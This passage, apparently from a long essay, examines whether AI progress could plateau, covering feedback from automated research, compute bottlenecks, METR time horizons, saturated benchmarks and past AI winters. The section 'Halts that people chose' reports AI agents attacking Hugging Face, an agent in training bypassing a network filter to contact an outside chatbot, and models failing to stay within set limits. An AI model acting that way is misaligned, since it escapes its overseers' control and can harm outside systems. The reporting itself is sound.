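The model also assumes that AI systems can do all of the research. If they stall before they can do so, the research effort comes from people and grows no faster than their number and tools allow.

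### Estimates of r

When a technology and the effort behind it both grow at steady rates, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's. For chips, a doubling every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year, while effort that rises 18-fold in 43 years grows by about 6.7 per cent a year. So r for chips is about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Chips, which Thorstad uses as an example of ideas running out, would therefore have produced an explosion if they had been able to design chips without any other scarce input.

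In the economy as a whole, r appears to be much lower. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, and their figures imply an r of roughly a third. Research productivity can therefore fall whether r is above or below 1. The value of r is below 1 if ideas get harder to find faster than better technology adds researchers.

Published estimates for AI software are close to 1 and very uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, reports about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good development records. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research group, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

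*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that r is about 1. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples each year, so the two grow at the same rate. Both figures are rough. The estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper collects range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If effort triples in each case, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

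These numbers don't show whether the loop would accelerate, but they give some reason to think it would not fade quickly. Even at 0.4, near the bottom of both ranges, the model implies that software keeps improving, though each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last.

### Whether fixed compute blocks the loop

AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments as well as to run. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend nearly all their time waiting.

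Economists describe this with a formula in which research effort depends on researchers, L, and experimental compute, E:

effort = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Suppose L and E both start at 1 and E stays fixed. If ρ is −1, adding researchers can at most double the effort. If ρ is −0.25, it can raise the effort at most 16-fold. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

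In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether researchers and compute can replace each other, using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One version of their model implied that they can, but another, which accounted for experiments on the best models growing with the models, implied that they cannot. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that laboratories randomly allocate staff and compute to some of their teams. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

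If the pessimists are right that fixed compute limits AI researchers to doubling the effort, an explosion is impossible. But the doubled effort continues year after year, and R and A both keep growing steadily.

Fixed compute would produce a real ceiling only if better algorithms stopped helping. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which ability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

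C = min(A, T) × T

While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise ability. Once A exceeds T, ability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. The example draws on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many past improvements help mainly in large training runs. In a world like this, better algorithms would not let AI end a stall caused by a shortage of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their employers were preparing large runs. If chips stopped improving, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that do more with the same machines, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

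Compute might not stay fixed either, because capable AI earns money that buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the research loop. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads fast enough. But the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which a stall might prevent.

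### How much AI research AI did in 2026

Most of the recent figures come from the laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of its own research, in which Claude was rated as "leading" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

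The two results are compatible. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work. The calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and the share of work in the index may not match the share of time.

Also in September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The website Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

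OpenAI's researchers are using these systems more. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart from the company's report in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. But spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much faster they make discoveries. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks that September and read them as flat.

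Anthropic has measured the benefit more directly. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview's research decisions were better than those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an agent can easily write more code than a task needs. Workers can also misjudge their own speed, and a METR study in 2025 found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

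### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate to work out whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to that score. With r at about 1, progress accelerates on its own only if those 4.5 points also more than double research effort. They calculate that each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

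Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the 15 per cent needed to sustain an acceleration would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. The feedback was therefore too weak, even on the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

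At 9 per cent a point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half. If the numbers of people and chips stayed the same, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, which happens to match the row for r = 0.7 in the table above. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, each doubling would take about 1.65 times as long as the last.

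The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year in which AI went from being of doubtful use to doing much of the coding, so the latest points probably add more than the early ones did. But programming is only part of research, so a fourfold gain in programming would raise total effort less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note about the work, METR (2026) reviews the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out and doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

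METR has also run a test that doesn't rely on laboratories' reports, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further percentage point of improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500, and most of that time went on failed ideas. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about four percentage points.

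Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far reached only the low-hanging ones. If so, a burst of progress when a new model arrives is weak evidence of a lasting loop of self-improvement, since the model may quickly make the improvements within its reach and leave the rest to people. A better model can reach higher, but whether its improvements help to build the next model is an open question.

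Forecasts differ. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. In September more than twenty researchers, including Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a joint paper on the pace of AI. Some of its extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Clark and Pachocki work for companies with a commercial interest in automated research, while Hinton and Bengio are academics known for warning about AI.

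### Which stalls AI could end

A system that is good at improving software may be no better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving its own algorithms. Those algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI remained poor at managing people or running long projects, because progress at those tasks depends on data that better algorithms cannot supply. This is an economic version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

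The same problem can arise inside AI research. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI can improve only A₂, overall efficiency can never exceed A₁, so if the two start out equal, AI can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a program can check the result with little computation, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network, where a check may require an expensive training run.

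AI is therefore best placed to end a stall caused by wasteful software, because it could test thousands of small improvements that would each let the same chips do more. It is much less well placed to end a stall caused by models' inability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, since they would need that judgment to find a way to acquire it. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were failing in roughly this way.

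Even then, a narrow system might find the missing piece by accident. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that works only to raise its test scores and discovers a way of learning from far fewer examples. Models could then begin to improve at work where data are scarce.

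## Telling a plateau from a pause or a worn-out test

At least twice since 2024, journalists and researchers have announced that AI progress was stalling, and both times better models followed within months. A real stall would look much the same at first. Telling a real stall from a false alarm requires knowing how much a bend in a curve can prove, how test scores can level off while models keep improving, and when a company has chosen to stop.

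### Why a curve cannot announce its own ceiling

The usual argument for a coming plateau is that every exponential turns into an S-curve. An epidemic grows exponentially until it starts to run out of people to infect, and then it levels off. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + 2^(−t))

L is the ceiling. Time t counts in early doubling times from the midpoint, where y is half of L. Well before the midpoint, y is almost exactly L × 2^t, which is an ordinary exponential. The two curves separate slowly:

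| Position on the logistic | How far it lies below the exponential | Ceiling compared with the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings before the midpoint | 11% | 9 times |
| 2 doublings before | 20% | 5 times |
| 1 doubling before | 33% | 3 times |
| Midpoint | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 doubling after | 67% | 1.5 times |

The measurements are too rough to detect the early part of this gap. In January 2026 METR put GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 214 minutes, with a range from 117 to 480. If the exponential predicted 214 minutes but GPT-5 was actually on a logistic curve, one doubling before the midpoint, its true horizon would be 143 minutes, which is inside METR's range. At the midpoint it would be 107, just below the range. Averaging over several models narrows the uncertainty, but only so far, because METR tests them all on the same tasks. The choice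 of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's first figure for GPT-5, in August 2025, was 137 minutes, and a larger set of tasks raised it by 56 per cent.

By the time anyone can see the curve bend, the ceiling is only two or three times the current level. Before that, the curve is consistent with either a nearby ceiling or no ceiling.

### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve was typically off by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential.

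The comparison favours Ge and colleagues' curve, as they acknowledge. They fitted it by minimising the squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, a 10 per cent error on GPT-5 counts over a thousand times as much as a 10 per cent error on GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it.

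The fitted curve's ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint, which fell in spring 2025. The best models then had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the implied ceiling was three to four hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, and its January table listed the model at 320 minutes, but the fit didn't include it. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes, they would not have reached 12 hours until late summer 2026.

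METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't fit logistic curves. When the data cover only the left side of the S-curve, small differences in them lead to "wildly different asymptotes". This is right, but it also means METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling further up.

Ge and colleagues' second model holds up better. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning training that developers added from 2024, each with its own S-curve. They prove that such a product can keep growing roughly exponentially while new components arrive, and that it levels off after the last one. The fit puts the midpoint of the S-curve for basic models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. The second date is an extrapolation, and nothing published since then has confirmed it. But it is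 plausible that exponential progress ends when breakthroughs stop, and fitting curves can't determine when that will happen.

### Betting on how long a trend will last

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives three examples of predicting too early that a trend would level off, and treats the February fit as the worst. In the other two, United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters predicted the same for the growth of solar power, year after year, while installations kept growing. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but says it need not do so at the moment someone analyses it.

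He also gives a case where the flattening was real. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limit and was replaced by a better one. It then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the trend has run for *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is s ÷ (a + s). Counting from 2019, AI's trend is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent.

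The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. The faster growth since 2024 is only about two years old, so by the same rule it has an even chance of ending within the next two years. If the rule holds over very long periods, the chance that the seven-year trend lasts another 3,000 years is about 0.2 per cent. Lindy's law therefore makes an eventual end to the trend nearly certain, but it can't be used to predict how capable AI will be by then. It is most useful as an argument against confident claims that the trend is about to end.

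### Time horizons and their limits

METR measures a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths. Its estimates of how fast the horizon doubles have changed as new models arrived:

| Estimate | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | | |
| January 2026 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| Models up to April 2026 | 188 days | 129 days | |

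The last row comes from a dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses figures from METR's results file. In March 2026, between the last two rows, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that stops a curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. Anyone who compared an uncorrected value for one model with a corrected value for the next could have mistaken the difference for a slowdown.

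The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

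A harder problem is that equal doublings of the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compares this with how long it took a person. Difficulty mostly rises with length, but it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a much smaller gain in ability than it would need for the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

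This matters for tasks longer than those METR has now. If difficulty rose steeply with length beyond 30 hours, horizons would seem to stall while models kept improving at the old pace. If difficulty levelled off, horizons would rise sharply even if the models improved little. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect either, or to expect the present relationship to continue.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a warning about time horizons above 16 hours, because it has too few long tasks to measure them well. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and few come close to that. If five tasks in a set took more than 16 hours, a model that solved two of them would get a very different horizon from one that solved three, and one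 lucky run could account for the difference. If every later model also scored "at least 16 hours", the chart would look flat.

The chart can also hide a slowdown. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models it thinks are likely to push the frontier, so disappointing releases may never appear. METR says it has limited capacity and tries to cover notable releases. The chart received no new points between May and November 2026, but that gap reflected METR's tasks and staff and is not evidence about the models. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

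### Tests that fill up

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so the top score can no longer rise, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The S-shape here comes from the scale. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so the curve flattens near the top even when improvement is steady. Psychologists and Epoch AI avoid this by using the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Measured that way, going from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months is a gain of about 6.6 units. Another gain of the same size over the next 14 months would raise the score to 99.997 per cent, an increase of less than three percentage points.

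Errors in a test can lower the ceiling further. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it changed 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Because of the correction, the 5 and 97.6 per cent scores come from different sets of problems. The correction can't explain a rise that large, but it might have explained a much smaller one.

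### The Epoch index

A single test stops measuring progress once models score near its maximum, so Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together from the models' results, which lets harder tests replace worn-out ones while keeping scores comparable over time. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 9 points a year in the first period, 12 in the second and 16 in the third. Epoch AI estimates the recent trend at 14 to 15 points a year.

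A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability doubles with every five points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which fits the recent estimates.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of AI ability and checks how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. This is a stricter method than the one behind the February S-curve. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

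Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such statements about speed. They need a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature, and he thinks no measure of AI ability has one. If he is right, nobody can say whether progress has accelerated or slowed by half. A true plateau is easier to detect because it takes only a ranking of models, in which no new model would beat the old ones at anything that matters.

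### Two false alarms

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from enlarging the main stage of training had levelled off.

These reports seem to have been accurate. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model, and withdrew it from its developer service within five months. The midpoint that Ge and colleagues calculated for basic models falls in the same month as the reports. The mistake was to treat one input as the whole of progress. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and in December it announced o3, which did far better on difficult tests. Progress on the Epoch index was faster in the eight months after o1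 than in the 21 months before it.

GPT-5 caused the second alarm, in August 2025. Many people had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it seemed only somewhat better than OpenAI's previous model. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport considered the possibility that AI would not get much better. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on an online forum, gives METR's first measurement of GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3.

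Whether that was slow depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. It came out 29 days after Grok 4, and a gain of that size in 29 days means a doubling every three months. Its gain over o3, released in April, means a doubling every six and a half months.

The forum's readers compared the result with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 25 minutes, and one reader called this strong evidence against the scenario's steepest curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. He correctly predicted that no model would reach four hours that year. But by Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached it early in 2026, so the curve was off by only a few months.

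Another reader noted that models had scored 75 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, when the scenario called for 85 per cent by the end of August. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500 in the set, that models failed most often. At least 59 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge of the checks might have scored only about 84 per cent.

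In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought horizons might reach 8 hours by then, and he took the shortfall as a reason to expect slower progress than the fastest forecasts. But he also calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, which made progress in 2025 about 50 per cent faster than the long-run rate.

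### Halts that people chose

In 2026 companies began to hold back models they could have trained or released. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on upcoming products for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. At the end of the month The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

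None of this is evidence of a barrier to more powerful AI. OpenAI stopped because its models did things it had not authorised, and their skill at getting past controls was part of the problem. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes it as very intelligent but very poor at judging what users want.

A longer halt by the whole industry would be harder to interpret. Two years without new models would leave the Epoch index about 30 points below its trend, just as a technical limit would. The inputs would differ, because developers who have agreed to stop leave their chips idle or use them for something else. Outsiders can't always see this, and a company with a disappointing model might call the delay a safety measure. In OpenAI's case the release of a stronger model within weeks makes that unlikely.

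Release dates also mislead because companies finish models long before the public sees them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included.

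### Readings from November 2026

METR assessed those models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing research.

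Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take the explanation largely on trust. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. All three dispute the cause of the acceleration, but none claims that progress was flattening.

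OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October, the share of its own staff's research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. If the tasks were otherwise alike, the agents' time horizon more than doubled in seven months.

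In his November article, Naam looks at the same figures at 80 per cent reliability and finds much shorter horizons, about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. These are at least 33 times shorter than the index would predict. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The short horizons are good evidence that tidy tests overstate what agents can do in real work. The slow growth is weaker evidence, because the tasks were not fixed. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If people hand over harder work each time a model gets better, the success rate can stay level while ability rises. The same report puts progress on OpenAI's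 version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

On 20 November METR published its first large revision of the time horizon since January, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The revision added tasks that would take people far longer, and others that call for judgement. Growth was still exponential on tasks with automatic checks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did much worse on other tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

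### Signs of a real plateau

A flat stretch has to last long enough to rule out measurement error. If horizons normally double every four months, a year without any gain leaves models at an eighth of the expected level, well beyond the factor of about two by which a single estimate may be off. At a doubling every seven months the shortfall after a year would be a little over threefold, which is still enough if several models agree. Other signs are harder to put a number on:

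| Sign of a real plateau | Reading in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best models make no gain for a year or more | Absent. The longest recent gaps were gaps in measurement |
| Several tests go flat together, with room left at the top | Absent. FrontierMath Tier 4 is flat because it is full |
| Unreleased models are flat too | Absent at Anthropic, where METR found faster progress |
| Compute and research effort keep growing while ability does not | Absent. Ability was still rising |
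| New training methods fail to restart progress | Untested since reasoning took over from larger pre-training |
| Tasks without automatic checks stop improving | Unknown. METR found models weak, but has no earlier results to compare |

The last row is the most important to watch because a shortage of reliable checks is the most plausible source of a lasting limit on present methods. A weak first result doesn't establish a ceiling, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in six months. If METR's staff still find the models' test designs useless after another two or three generations of models, while coding and mathematics scores keep rising, that would be the first good evidence of a plateau in judgement.

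## Whether a stall would last

If every measure of AI stayed flat for years, people would know that progress had stalled but not how long the stall would last. Cappelen and colleagues rely on this when they reply that shortages of data and the limits of present designs may matter less over millennia than over decades. They don't argue the point further, but they need to, because barriers don't disappear with time alone. A stall ends when somebody finds a way round whatever caused it, so its length depends on whether a way round exists and how many people keep looking for one.

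### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the best-known reason to expect a stall to end, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. He counts a technology as possible if physical laws and the available materials allow it.

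Research choices this decade affect only the order in which capabilities arrive. A neglected capability may be developed indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make it so easy to develop directly that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom doesn't present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if no amount of effort could achieve some physically possible capability, or if people could develop a technology but never did, even though research went on. A technical plateau would have to be one of these exceptions. The brain shows that physics allows human-level intelligence, so a defender of the plateau must claim either that research will stop or that this capability is out of reach for good.

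He also asks what could make technology as a whole level off above its present state but below the point at which it would radically change human life. He finds no law of nature that would do so. Difficulty could block progress permanently only if the goal were an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so that nobody could build it by trial and error or from parts tested separately. If the goal instead requires many hard steps that people can take one at a time, progress will be slow, but they will still reach it.

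Bostrom's description doesn't fit capable AI, because developers train it by trial and error and can often delete a large share of a finished network's weights with little loss. The description better fits the task of making extremely powerful AI safe, since a serious failure might leave nobody to correct it.

One part of his argument does not carry over to the technical plateau. He thinks a general halt is unlikely because the barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together, whereas the technical plateau requires only that AI be blocked. But the other fields would keep advancing, and some would help AI research, for instance through better brain scanners or drugs that sharpened researchers' minds. The barrier to AI would therefore have to hold against people who were better equipped each century.

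### A yearly chance that the stall ends

Suppose that AI has stalled below the dangerous level, and that each year there is the same small chance *p* that someone finds a way past the barrier. The stall then lasts *t* years with probability (1 − p)^t. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

The barrier may be impossible to pass. If *c* is the credence, or degree of belief, that it is, and *p* is the yearly chance of passing it otherwise, the probability that the stall lasts *t* years is c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^t. If *c* is 10 per cent and *p* is 0.1 per cent, the probability that the stall lasts 3,000 years is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 14 per cent.

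| Yearly chance of a way past | Stall lasts 50 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years | 3,000 years, with 10% credence in a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | practically zero | 10% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 74% | 77% |

If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 0.1 per cent, a stall has a 14 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years, and 10 of those 14 percentage points come from the credence in a ceiling. Raising that credence from 10 to 20 per cent lifts the total to 24 per cent. Raising the yearly chance of a breakthrough to 1 per cent lowers the total only to 10 per cent, practically all of it from the ceiling. Evidence about chips and data helps to estimate how soon people might get past a barrier, but it has very little bearing on whether a ceiling exists, so it can hardly change the 3,000-year figure.

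The bottom row is the exception, because a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent means an average wait of ten thousand years for a breakthrough. Anyone who thinks the problem could be that hard can expect a very long stall without believing in a ceiling.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of a stall ending also makes a long stall more likely. Someone who thinks that 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent are equally likely should give the stall a 37 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. Using the average of the two rates, about 0.5 per cent, would give a chance of practically zero.

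### How the AI winters ended

AI has stalled before, and those stalls give a rough idea of the rate. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. He found that results had fallen far short of researchers' promises, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion". Programs of the time solved problems by trying out possibilities, which multiply with every step. With 30 options at each step, there are about 590 trillion possible ten-step plans. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. Britain ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

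Funding for AI returned from about 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge as written if-then rules. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan announced a large national project to build a new generation of computers, and Britain, worried about falling behind, began funding AI research again in 1983.

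Expert systems then disappointed too. The rules multiplied until they were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, because ordinary desktop machines had become as fast and cost much less. DARPA cut its funding again. Historians often date the end of this winter to about 1993. If only a clear return to rapid progress counts, the end might be 2012, when a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

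That network relied on ideas more than twenty years old. Researchers had popularised its training method in 1986 and developed its basic design by 1989. They lacked fast enough chips and enough training examples, and both eventually came from outside the field. Video-game players had paid for the development of graphics processors, and people had posted large numbers of photographs online. This is the indirect route that Bostrom describes, and it didn't require anyone to keep funding AI.

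Lighthill was largely right about the methods he examined. The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, but programs can now learn which possibilities are worth considering and ignore the rest. So a barrier can be permanent for one method while the field gets past it.

If we use the later date for the second winter, the two stalls lasted about 6 and 25 years. Two endings in 31 years is a rate of about 6 per cent a year, some sixty times the 0.1 per cent used above. Two cases are a very small sample, and both come from the early decades of the field, when good ideas were probably easier to find. The winters were also partly failures of funding, which can end faster than a scientific problem. Still, anyone who defends the plateau with a rate as low as 0.1 per cent has to explain why the next stall would be so much harder to break.

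### Technologies that stopped

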